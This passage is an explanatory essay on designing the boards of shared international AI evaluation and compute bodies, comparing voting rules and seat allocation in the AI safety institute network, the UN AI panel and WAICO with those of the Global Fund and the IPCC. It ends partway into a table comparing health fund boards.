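# Designing governance boards for shared international AI evaluation and compute bodies

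## Shared AI bodies and the boards that govern them

Governments, AI developers, independent testers and civil society groups are beginning to set up institutions that test AI systems jointly or pool computing power. A board usually makes decisions on behalf of all the participants. Its voting members set the institution's strategy, budget and rules, and appoint its chief executive.

Suppose testers at a joint testing institution conclude that a new AI model from a company in a member country gives real help to a person of modest skill who wants to break into a power grid's control systems. The finding goes to the institution's board, where several members want to publish it and the government of the company's home country wants to keep it confidential. The company gave the testers access voluntarily, and it tells the board that it may not do so again.

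The decision is hard even if everyone acts in good faith. Publication would warn other governments and the model's customers, but it would also show attackers where to look. If the institution publishes everything, it may soon have no models to test. Members, however, have little reason to pay for an institution that never publishes. The board's decision depends a good deal on rules its founders wrote before anyone had heard of this model: who holds a seat, whether the home government may vote on its own case, whether one objection can block publication, and whether the largest contributor has more votes than the rest.

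### What the members share

In an AI evaluation, testers give a system tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves in relation to a particular risk. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) gives cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse as examples. It also reports that, in late 2024, testers could not determine whether a system might act on its own in unexpected ways, and that it was uncertain how well test results carry over to the real world. The board would therefore receive the power-grid finding as an uncertain judgement, and a reluctant member could always cite that uncertainty.

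Adan and colleagues argue that sharing test results spares institutes from repeating each other's work and informs those that have no access to the models. Common procedures also make it easier for developers to work with evaluators in several countries. But a company may refuse voluntary testing if it knows that the results will be shared, and a government may not want to hand over findings that concern its national security. An institute may also withhold details of a model's architecture, or its own techniques for drawing out hidden abilities, because a rival could use either to build a stronger system.

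Adan and colleagues respond by sorting information according to its sensitivity. Institutes can exchange testing software, definitions of an AI incident, or lessons from their own setup with very little risk. Methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. This is sensible for a loose network but awkward for a board, because some of the members voting on a finding may have no right to see the evidence for it.

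A shared compute facility is a data centre, or a block of time on one, that several parties pay for and several use. The large machines that train and run advanced AI cost more than most countries or universities can afford alone, and the European supercomputing undertaking EuroHPC already pools public money for them. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General argued for a Global Fund for AI, whose aims include affordable computing power for developing countries (Guterres, in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*). A company might join a shared facility to obtain machine time or to win customers for its chips. Machine time is scarce, and an hour that one member uses is lost to the others, so the board of a compute facility, unlike that of a testing body, will argue mostly about how much time each member gets and whether those who paid more should come first.

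### Board, secretariat and technical panel

A board meets only a few times a year, so it cannot run a laboratory. A secretariat of permanent staff, led by a chief executive, does the daily work and carries out the board's decisions. In the power-grid case, the secretariat would have negotiated access to the model, hired the testers, drafted the report and prepared the question for the board.

Many institutions add a technical panel of experts who judge evidence or applications and do not represent any country or organisation. In a shared AI evaluation body, the panel would check whether the testers designed their tasks well, whether a second team would get the same result, and whether the conclusion follows from the data. The board would then decide whether to publish the results, when, and in how much detail.

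The two jobs are harder to separate than this suggests, because calling a model "dangerous" involves both a measurement and a value judgement. Experts can measure how often the model helped an unskilled tester succeed. How much help is too much depends on how much risk is tolerable, a question that Adan and colleagues consider normative enough to leave out of the institute network's work entirely. A body that publishes findings about named models cannot avoid this question, because if its board does not set the threshold, its experts will set one without saying so.

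### The vocabulary of voting

One imaginary board can show what the main terms mean. It has eighteen voting seats: six for governments, six for AI developers, and six for independent evaluators and civil society groups. Every member votes on a motion to publish the power-grid finding.

A *constituency* is a set of countries or organisations that share one seat. Kenya, Ethiopia and Lesotho might share one of the six government seats, and they would have to decide among themselves how to cast its vote. If Kenya favoured publication and the other two did not, the board would probably receive only a vote against publication and not learn of Kenya's support.

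A *voting group* is a set of seats whose votes the board counts separately. Suppose publication requires a double majority, meaning more than half of the government seats and more than half of the developer seats. It then needs four governments and four developers, so three developers can block it even if the other fifteen board members are in favour.

*Parity* means that two or more voting groups have equal voting strength, whatever their size or contribution. The imaginary board has parity because each group holds six seats. A board of twelve governments and four developers could reach parity only by giving votes different weights. Each group would hold half of the total vote, so each developer's vote would count for 12.5 per cent of the total and each government's for about 4.2 per cent, a ratio of three to one.

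Under *consensus*, the board adopts a decision without a vote when no member formally objects. The home government can therefore block publication of a finding even if seventeen other members want to publish it. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a member with doubts can stay silent and let the decision pass.

A *supermajority* is any required share of votes above one half. Two thirds of eighteen votes is twelve, so a *blocking minority* of seven votes against is enough to defeat the motion.

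*Bloc voting* occurs when the members of a group agree on a position and vote together. If all six developers oppose publication, they need one more vote to reach the seven required to block it, and the home government is an obvious place to seek it. This risk is worth considering early in any design, because under a two-thirds rule, a group that holds a third of the seats and votes together needs only one ally to veto a decision.

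### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is the existing international AI body closest in purpose to the imaginary testing institution. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to link theirs as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they set the first meeting for 20 and 21 November that year in San Francisco. Adan and colleagues list ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

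The network started without a board. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and described it as more a gathering of separate entities than an entity in itself. Under such an arrangement, the institute that ran the test and its government decide whether to publish the power-grid finding and whom to tell first. The other members can make requests but have no part in the decision.

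Adan and colleagues proposed giving the network more structure. Countries with an established institute would be core members with voting rights. Countries with younger efforts would be associate members, able to join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. Specific Chinese organisations or researchers might join as associates or observers, because the United States and its allies are reluctant to include the Chinese government. Adan and colleagues limited companies to observer status because a fuller role could lead to real or perceived capture, in which one interest controls decisions at the expense of the body's purpose.

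Their proposed secretariat is unusual because it looks more like a small executive board than a staff. It would consist of representatives of member countries, with permanent places for those with the most developed institutes (probably the United Kingdom and the United States at the time) and perhaps one to three rotating places for others. Whatever the body is called, giving some countries permanent places would partly decide who governs.

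### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a quite different body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, contains the terms of reference for both. The panel has 40 members. According to Guterres, the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, after the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

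The members serve in a personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a government or an employer. This is a technical panel whose members were appointed by a political assembly. It assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and states decide policy. Guterres expected the panel's first report to inform the opening session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

The panel could therefore describe the evidence on models that help with attacks on power grids, and governments could use that description as they liked. However, the draft terms of reference that the UN (2025) circulated in July limited both the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain. This boundary would cause problems for an evaluation body, because the ability to break into control systems is as useful to an army as to a criminal.

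### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has, at least on paper, the most conventional structure of the three. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and may grant observer status, and a Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China.

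How the Council votes is harder to establish. Xinhua's report of the signing contains no voting rule. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, but its decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no treaty text attached. The text seems to be public, since *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published it, but the article does not reproduce the voting provisions. These accounts also don't establish whether every member sits on the Council.

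The missing decision rule would matter greatly at WAICO's present size. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight further signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the total had reached 38. If all of them ratified and each had one vote on the Council, a simple majority would take 20 votes and a two-thirds majority 26, whereas under consensus any one member could block a decision. The list of organs is consistent with all three rules, although they would produce very different organisations.

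WAICO was not yet fully operational in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement and that preparations for full operation were still under way. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as a date of entry into force, but applies it to the agreement in one place and to the Russian decree in another, so it is weak evidence of when WAICO came into legal existence.

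The first systematic attempt to place WAICO among other AI institutions appeared in June 2026, a month before the signing, so it is already partly out of date. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared fifteen institutions and instruments. They scored each out of five, adding a point for every one of these features it had: defined membership, rules for voting, a budget, a secretariat and a charter open to the public. WAICO scored one, while the institute network and the UN arrangements (panel and dialogue together) scored three each. They wrote that it was undefined who would pay for WAICO and who would make its decisions.

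The agreement has since given WAICO a charter and provided for a secretariat, and its signatories are the founding members. Public accounts still give few details of the budget and voting rules, the two items from which a designer can learn most about power.

Guey and colleagues also built an index of purpose. They scored each founding document 0, ½ or 1 for how strongly it stresses each of five principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The index can range from −2 to +3. The institute network scored −1, the UN arrangements 0 and WAICO +2. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because they scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and early declarations tend to be broad.

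However, later descriptions of WAICO's work agree with the index. India's World lists its mandate as capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability, open-source ecosystems and coordination with UN processes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, has a similar list. Neither list includes model testing. WAICO's Council might therefore never face the power-grid vote itself, but it could well vote on technical standards for how others test models.

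360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists WAICO's 29 original signatories, ten of them African and twelve Asian. Only Kenya was also among the network's ten initial members. Because China was outside the original network and the United States is outside WAICO, a finding about a leading model could easily concern a country that has no seat, no vote and no obligation to respond. In the opening example, by contrast, the country with the dangerous model sits on the board and can argue its case there.

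### Why the evidence comes from older institutions

None of these bodies yet provides evidence of how a board behaves over time. The institute network began with no decision procedure, the UN panel's members took up their posts in February 2026, and WAICO was still preparing to operate that November. A designer therefore cannot learn from AI bodies what happens when a third of a board votes together for ten years, or when the largest contributor threatens to leave.

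Institutions for health, climate, labour and research have faced such situations for decades and have left a record in statutes, minutes, audits and outside reviews. Some also have the same kinds of members. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for instance, seats governments, companies and civil society groups on one board.

How well their experience applies to AI bodies depends on the problem each rule was meant to solve. Koremenos and colleagues, whose work Guey and colleagues draw on, argued in 2001 that an institution's membership and decision rules vary with the kind of cooperation problem its members face. Dividing a limited budget among countries is a similar problem whether the money buys medicine or computing time, so the older evidence should be a fairly good guide to rules on contributions, seats and majorities. It is likely to be a weaker guide to rules on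 secrecy, because a health fund seldom has to vote on a document that could itself help an attacker, and the developers on an AI board would be judging findings about their own products and those of their direct competitors.

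## Deciding what the board votes on and what experts decide

A developer with a seat on the board has an interest in any vote about its own model, whatever majority the vote requires. A designer can avoid many such votes by deciding beforehand which questions go to the board. That decision comes before the choice of a voting rule, because no single rule suits every question. A two-thirds vote is a reasonable requirement for approving a budget, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can break into a control system.

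As a rule of thumb, a question belongs with the technical panel if more careful testing could settle a disagreement about it. If people could agree on every measurement and still disagree, as they might about how much risk is tolerable, the board has to decide. Once the board has set a general policy, the secretariat can usually apply it to particular cases.

Most decisions mix these elements, so the designer has to separate them. The table shows one way to do this for six decisions that an AI evaluation or compute body will face.

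| Decision | Board | Technical panel | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Lists the risks to test for | Chooses and revises the tests | Runs or commissions them |
| Verdict on a model | Sets the threshold in advance | Decides whether the model crosses it | Supplies the records |
| Publication of the verdict | Writes the disclosure rule | Checks the public text against the findings | Publishes under the rule |
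| Accreditation of evaluators | Sets the criteria | A separate panel decides each case | Handles applications |
| Computing time | Divides the hours among purposes | Ranks applications for each purpose | Schedules the machine |
| Budget | Decides | Advises on the cost of testing | Drafts |

### Reasons for and against

*Test methods* go out of date quickly, which is the main reason to leave them to experts. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper on testing standards for the European Union, cites research in which rewording the questions substantially altered a model's results. It adds that a test becomes less reliable as its questions leak into training data. A board that meets a few times a year could not keep the methods current, and its developer members might see the questions before their models were tested on them.

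The argument for a board vote is that governments are more likely to follow standards they have adopted themselves. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards commission, works this way. Expert committees assess additives and pesticide residues, and the commission, made up of 188 countries and the European Union, uses their evidence to develop standards, according to *Evaluating existing Independent and Intergovernmental Panels in Animal Health* (Valsson, 2025), a preliminary draft. Unlike an additive, however, an AI model may change between meetings.

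The verdict on a model depends on a threshold, which the board should set before anyone tests the model. Suppose the board counts a model as dangerous if it raises an unskilled attacker's success rate by 20 percentage points. Testers record 5 successes in 100 attempts without the model and 30 in 100 with it, a rise of 25 points. With samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points, which includes the threshold. The panel cannot give a verdict unless the board has also decided whether the best estimate or the bottom of the range must reach the threshold. If the board leaves this open, it will have to decide once everyone knows whose model is at stake. A fixed threshold may miss a danger nobody foresaw. The board can revise it, but preferably only for later models.

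*Publication* is harder to assign to either the board or the experts. Experts have no special authority to weigh a public warning against the help it may give attackers. But if the board votes on every finding, the developer and its home government can bargain over each one. A disclosure rule avoids most of this. It might require the secretariat to publish the result within 30 days and restrict the details that would help an attacker. The board would then need to vote only if it wanted to withhold a finding. A body that relies on voluntary testing will probably have to give companies time to reply or repair the fault, so that they remain willing to submit their models.

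*Accreditation* determines which organisations may test on the body's behalf. On the example board, evaluators would vote on their competitors and developers would vote on their future examiners, which is a strong reason to use a separate panel. A small firm may not survive losing its accreditation, so it needs somewhere to appeal. An outside arbitrator would be better than the board for hearing appeals, because board members would have the same conflicts of interest.

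*Computing time* raises a similar conflict, since many members will also apply for it. An expert panel can rank applications, but ranking on technical merit alone may favour laboratories that already have good machines. The board can correct for this openly by reserving, say, 30 per cent of the hours for countries without a large computer and letting the panel rank applications within that share.

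*The budget* should be the board's decision, because its members pay and have to account for the money at home. A technical panel would be judging the value of its own work if it set the budget. But a board that controls the money can also influence decisions it has formally delegated to experts.

### The Global Fund's review panel and inspector general

The Global Fund's board includes both donors and representatives of developing countries, many of which apply to the Fund for money. Its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022) therefore assign an independent Technical Review Panel to assess applications. The secretariat receives the applications and commissions the panel. The panel reviews them and makes recommendations, the board approves the funding, and the secretariat negotiates the grant agreements.

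The panel only makes recommendations, and the bylaws don't require the board to follow them. A compute facility that copies this arrangement should specify what its board may do with a ranking it dislikes. If the board can move a single application up the list, members can trade favours, and the panel's ranking becomes a starting point for negotiation. If the board can only accept the list or return it with written reasons, a member who wants a different result has to argue for different criteria in front of the others.

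The Global Fund also has an inspector general, who independently checks the controls on the Fund's main risks. The inspector general reports directly to the board through its Audit and Finance Committee, not to the executive director, so the executive director has no formal opportunity to soften a report about the secretariat. In an AI evaluation body, an inspector general could investigate whether staff had leaked a developer's model or shown one government a result early.

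The arrangement offers less protection against the board itself. The board selects the inspector general, assesses the inspector's performance and can appoint a replacement. It also approves the work plans and budgets of the Fund's other bodies. Members of the Fund's Independent Evaluation Panel must be institutionally independent of the secretariat, the board and its committees, but the panel is advisory and also gives its assurance to the board. The bylaws establish who may do what, but they don't show how often the board has overruled its experts, which a designer would also want to know.

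### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, assesses climate research for its 195 member governments and lets them negotiate the wording of the experts' conclusions, but only in the short summary for policymakers. According to the IPCC (2024), governments accept the underlying report without discussing it line by line with the scientists. After acceptance, the report may change only to make minor editorial corrections or to keep it consistent with the approved summary.

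In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes how the panel handles a disputed sentence. Delegates comment, and the scientists explain the sentence or propose new wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the scientists in an informal huddle. If many are, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the governments can record the disagreement or agree to delete the sentence. The work is slow. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which reports on environmental talks, describes delegates working until two in the morning at the March 2023 session.

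The scientists have some power in these sessions because they judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the underlying report (Hughes 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). De Pryck recounts that governments once nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The scientists threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, measured how revision and approval change the summaries. They compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. In the one summary they traced completely, on climate impacts, they counted 886 revisions. The scientists made 598 of these after governments sent written comments but before the approval session, and these mostly improved clarity, rigour and explanation.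 The other 288 were made during the session and focused more on policy relevance, fuller examples and emphasis.

Mach and colleagues also found large cuts in politically sensitive passages, which make the process look less benign than these totals do. In a summary on reducing emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The same summary lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or income group. A count of revisions doesn't capture such cuts well, because a corrected comma and a deleted figure may each count as one revision. Christopher Field, one of the study's four authors, had also been a member of the IPCC's Bureau, so the study is partly an insider's account.

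Other cases point in both directions. According to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, a leaked draft of the 2023 summary listed "vested interests" among the obstacles to ambitious change, but the final version did not. Comparing the two versions does not show who removed the phrase. The carbon budget, which links warming to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, survived opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil in 2013. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors were ready to defend it partly because warnings during the review had led them to prepare support for each sentence.

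Defenders of line-by-line approval say it gives governments ownership of the science. A government that has approved a sentence should find it harder to dispute that sentence in later negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers. But after approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked the IPCC to record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the report's findings.

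Experts can also publish without approval, but they may lose influence. TerraDaily reports that in late October 2025 governments failed to agree on a summary of the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*, with Saudi Arabia and the United States opposing references to phasing out fossil fuels. The programme released the report anyway, but at its assembly that December, delegates agreed to leave the report out of their decision on the programme's strategy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

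Line-by-line approval might work for an AI body's occasional reports on general trends, but it would work badly for verdicts on named models. The IPCC's governments fought hardest over material that sorted countries into groups, and every verdict on a model singles out one company and, usually, one country.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offers a compromise for general reports. A council of 40 states would start from the experts' text. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would need two thirds of the council, or 27 votes if all were present. This protects individual sentences well, but the report as a whole would also need two thirds, so 14 states could still refuse to approve it. A designer could address this by letting the experts publish in their own name if the council has not approved the report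 by a fixed date.

### Separating evaluators from those they judge

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among more bodies than either precedent does. Independent verification organisations are licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Their findings serve as evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows. Lawmakers define which risks and uses require evaluation, and standards bodies define what evaluators test against, but neither does any testing. A designation body decides which evaluators qualify and reviews their work, but it must not evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then be supervising its own work.

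Their rules on money are the most useful for a shared institution. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they note, a bank that could not get a top rating from one credit rating agency could go to another. To prevent this, they would require companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work without seeing the findings, so it could not reward convenient ones.

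Kalkar and colleagues also propose several levels of publication. The company and the designation body would receive the full report, and the public would always receive a statement of the result, its scope and its limitations. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

Much of this depends on institutions that do not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. The common fund also needs a law that compels companies to pay. An international body with voluntary members has no such law, and a developer that disliked its evaluator could leave. The body could still adopt two of the rules with little difficulty: whoever pays does not choose the evaluator, and whoever accredits evaluators does not test models.

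Paskov and colleagues propose giving more of the work to a single body, a taskforce of independent researchers. It would write the standards for evaluations in the European Union, vet outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of tests by companies, the EU's AI Office and third parties. If the EU placed the taskforce within the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, its members would have to be independent of industry, although companies could still give advice. Industry experts could be members if the EU placed it within the Advisory Forum instead.

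The two proposals conflict here. The taskforce would both write rules and check compliance with them, and Paskov and colleagues would let it include members from firms that audit models, even though it would vet such firms. A single group can revise a standard as soon as an audit exposes a weakness, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff several bodies. Paskov and colleagues list recruitment among the likely causes of failure, along with slow procedures and a false sense of security. A small AI body could reasonably keep its experts in one group, provided that anyone who works for an evaluator helps with test methods but takes no part in accreditation.

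### How the separation fails

Rules can bar board members from the technical panel's meetings but still let them decide who sits on the panel, how much it can spend and when its conclusions are released.

Appointments are the least visible of these routes. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the IPCC's summaries in its fifth and sixth assessment rounds, and that all but one of these countries had a co-chair or a member on the bureau. This suggests that countries with bureau positions also tend to supply drafters, though it does not prove that the texts were biased. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, so any panel is likely to have some shared employers. It would be more worrying if members lost their places soon after an unfavourable finding, or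 if the board left a critical expert's seat empty for a year. Appointing experts for a single long term, without reappointment, would remove one means of putting pressure on them.

A board can also leave a finding formally untouched but refuse to pay for repeating the test. Pressure from large funders can have the same effect without a vote. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for retesting that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. The IPCC shows how exposed an expert body is without secure funding. Its October 2026 session ended without a budget for 2027, and a long-time participant warned in Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) that its trust fund could run out by 2028. Governments agreed on the budget on 4 December, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). In an AI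 body, signs of financial pressure would include late budgets, money that members tie to particular tests, and a cut in retesting the year after a damaging result.

Delay is easier to defend in public because there is often a good argument for it. The same IPCC session was the sixth since 2024 at which governments failed to agree on when to publish the next main reports (Asianet Newsable, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, 2026). Several countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, wanted two of the three reports to appear in 2029, after governments review their progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. Critics see this as obstruction, but Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Scientists from poorer countries need time to contribute,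 so observers can't tell a government's motive from the delay alone.

AI leaves much less room for delay. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so a verdict held for a quarterly board meeting may concern a model that the laboratory has already replaced. An evaluation body can make such delays visible by publishing the date the technical panel signed each verdict and the date the verdict became public. If favourable verdicts regularly appear within three weeks and unfavourable ones take three months, the board or the secretariat should explain the difference.

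## Choosing the stakeholder groups and dividing the seats

Once a designer has settled what the board will decide, they can start choosing its members by making four lists: who pays for the institution, who is affected by its decisions, who supplies what it tests, and who has expertise it needs. This is sounder than having the founders agree on a number of seats and bargain over them, which favours whoever is already part of the negotiations.

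Most of the funders of a body that tests AI models would be governments. Its decisions affect far more people, since a model that helps attackers break into a power grid endangers everyone who uses electricity. Developers supply the models and also have expertise, as do independent evaluators and universities.

Candidates that appear on several lists need the most thought. A government may fund the body, host a developer and need to protect its own power grid. The designer has to judge which interest would usually decide the government's vote and place it only in the group that shares that interest. Members of a group should want similar things, even if they are legally quite different. Expertise alone is a weak claim to a vote, because experts can serve on the technical panel.

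The designer then sets the voting strength of each group. Equal voting strength suits groups that need each other, since neither is likely to join a board on which the other can always outvote it. This equality is a political bargain and has little to do with how many people each group represents. Finally, each group chooses its own representatives, because a secretariat that chose them could pass over candidates it found difficult.

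### The Global Fund's twenty votes

The Global Fund has 20 voting board members with one vote each. Eight represent donor governments. Seven represent developing countries, one for each of the World Health Organization's six regions and one more for Africa. The other five are non-state members: a private foundation, the private sector, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) from a developed country, an NGO from a developing country, and a person who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Eight more people sit on the board without a vote, including the chair and the executive director.

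The bylaws split the five non-state members to form two voting groups of ten. The foundation and the private sector vote with the eight donors, while the NGOs and the affected communities vote with the seven developing countries. A contested motion has to pass in both groups.

The bylaws don't explain the split, but it seems to separate those who provide the money from those who spend or need it. Foundations and companies can be donors too. NGOs run many of the programmes that the Fund pays for, often for people whom ordinary health services miss, and affected communities depend on the results. The split also gives each side ten seats, with eight plus two on one side and seven plus three on the other.

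Under this arrangement, the three NGO and community members need only one developing-country government to join them to block a motion, according to *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund*, a study for the health policy organisation KFF (Kates, Michaud and Isbell, 2022). The study's interviewees considered this a key reason for civil society's unusual influence on the board.

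The private sector belongs less clearly in the donor group, because a drug company may want to sell to the programmes as well as support them. A company can also gain influence without extra votes, through committee posts. The participant list for the Global Fund's 51st board meeting shows someone from the drug company Merck as chair of the Ethics and Governance Committee.

Each constituency selects its own board member, normally for two years, and the board may set minimum standards for the selection. Members represent the constituencies that chose them, but the bylaws also require them to act in good faith in the best interests of the Fund. On an AI board, a delegate whose government had ordered her to keep the power-grid finding secret would have to reconcile the same two duties.

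### New donors without votes

The Global Fund's board was hard to enlarge because the donor side and the other side had ten voting seats each. By 2017, China, India, Kuwait, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had given or pledged money but had no place on the board. Together they had contributed about $504 million by 2016, including $317 million from Russia, according to Garmaise, in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board*. A voting seat for them would have given the donor side a majority of eleven to ten.

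In November 2017 the board instead converted a non-voting seat, once reserved for a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland, into one for governments that have pledged at least $10 million and are not part of a voting donor constituency. Garmaise reports that the board saw this as an interim measure until it could review its size, structure and voting rules.

The existing donors then wrote the terms on which newcomers could get a vote, set out in the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018). A new donor can join an existing constituency at any time if the members agree, however much it contributes. If no constituency will accept it, it has a right to a place only after committing $200 million over two three-year funding cycles, including at least $50 million in the first. An earlier proposal had asked for $50 million in each cycle, or $100 million in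 total. Six of the seven countries had a known pledge for 2017–2019, and each had promised $20 million or less.

A formula decides which donor constituencies get the eight voting seats. It adds up contributions over nine years, weighting the current funding cycle at 50 per cent, the previous one at 30 per cent and the one before that at 20 per cent. A constituency that provides at least one eighth (12.5 per cent) of the weighted total is guaranteed a seat. The remaining share is then divided by the remaining seats to set the next threshold. In the donors' example, one constituency provides 33 per cent, so the other 67 per cent is divided by seven seats, giving a threshold of 9.57 per cent. The process then repeats, normally with a floor of 6 per cent. A constituency that provides a third of the money therefore gets one vote, the same as one that provides a tenth.

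The interim seat still exists. South Korea and Qatar later filled it, and the Global Fund's *Constituencies* page lists additional public donors among the members without votes. The original categories now fit some countries less well. Russia and China once received grants from the Fund, and India was a donor while still receiving them. The donors' rules bar a country from belonging to constituencies on both sides, so a country that moves from receiving money to giving it has to choose one side.

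### Two seats for more than forty countries

African governments have the opposite complaint. Twenty-two countries in eastern and southern Africa share one voting seat and 24 in western and central Africa share another, according to the African Constituency Bureau, which supports both constituencies. The bureau says the two constituencies receive more than 70 per cent of the Fund's money and want at least one more seat. *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at 71 per cent of allocations in 2023, against 10 per cent of the votes.

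The bureau's most persuasive argument is that one board member can't fully represent countries with very different needs. South Africa wants to produce more of its own medicines, while South Sudan has no substantial drug industry and first needs health systems that the Fund trusts enough to let the country's own ministry manage grants. The same board member has to speak for both, and for 20 other countries, on each of about 20 topics.

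The request for a third seat first came up in 2014, but members soon dropped it and asked the African constituencies for more evidence. It returned between October 2023 and July 2024 but never reached the board's formal agenda. Nalugala and colleagues report that donors and civil society worried about the board's balance, and that many members did not want to change it shortly before a fundraising round. Others thought the African constituencies should make better use of the seats and staff support they already had. Nalugala and colleagues reply that better support and a third seat are compatible, which is true but doesn't show that the seat is necessary.

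Both sources argue for the change, and their evidence is stronger on fairness than on results. Nalugala and colleagues cite research suggesting that health programmes work better when countries own them. But they don't compare boards with more and fewer African seats, so it is still a reasonable guess that a third seat would improve the Fund's performance. Whether the distribution of votes is fair also depends on the measure. Africa has too few votes for the money it receives, but allocating votes by money contributed would give it even fewer. *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* divides each shared vote equally among the countries that share it. By that calculation, the United States had 5 per cent of all votes and Burundi had 0.25 per cent.

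The worry about balance is weaker than it sounds, because the two sides vote separately and an eleventh seat would not let one side outvote the other. The extra seat would mainly shift power within its own side. With a third African seat, African governments would go from 20 to 27 per cent of their side's votes, while the NGOs and communities would fall from 30 to 27 per cent. This may partly explain why civil society was unenthusiastic. A new donor seat would dilute the existing donors' votes in the same way.

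The board could settle both disputes by adding one seat to each side, but it would then have 22 voting members, and larger boards are harder to run. People interviewed for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* complained that the boards of some large health funds were unwieldy and that balancing constituencies slowed their decisions.

The African request was still being pursued in some form in July 2026, when several developing-country constituencies called for a broader review of the board's composition, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting, many constituencies warned against cutting delegation sizes to save money. Smaller delegations would probably do the most harm to a member who represents more than twenty governments.

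### The boards of Gavi and the Pandemic Fund

Two other health institutions have divided their seats differently. Gavi pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for outbreak preparedness. The table compares the voting seats on the Global Fund's board with those on the other two boards as they stood in 2022.

| Voting members | Global Fund | Gavi (2022) | Pandemic Fund (2022) |
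|---|---:|---:|---:|
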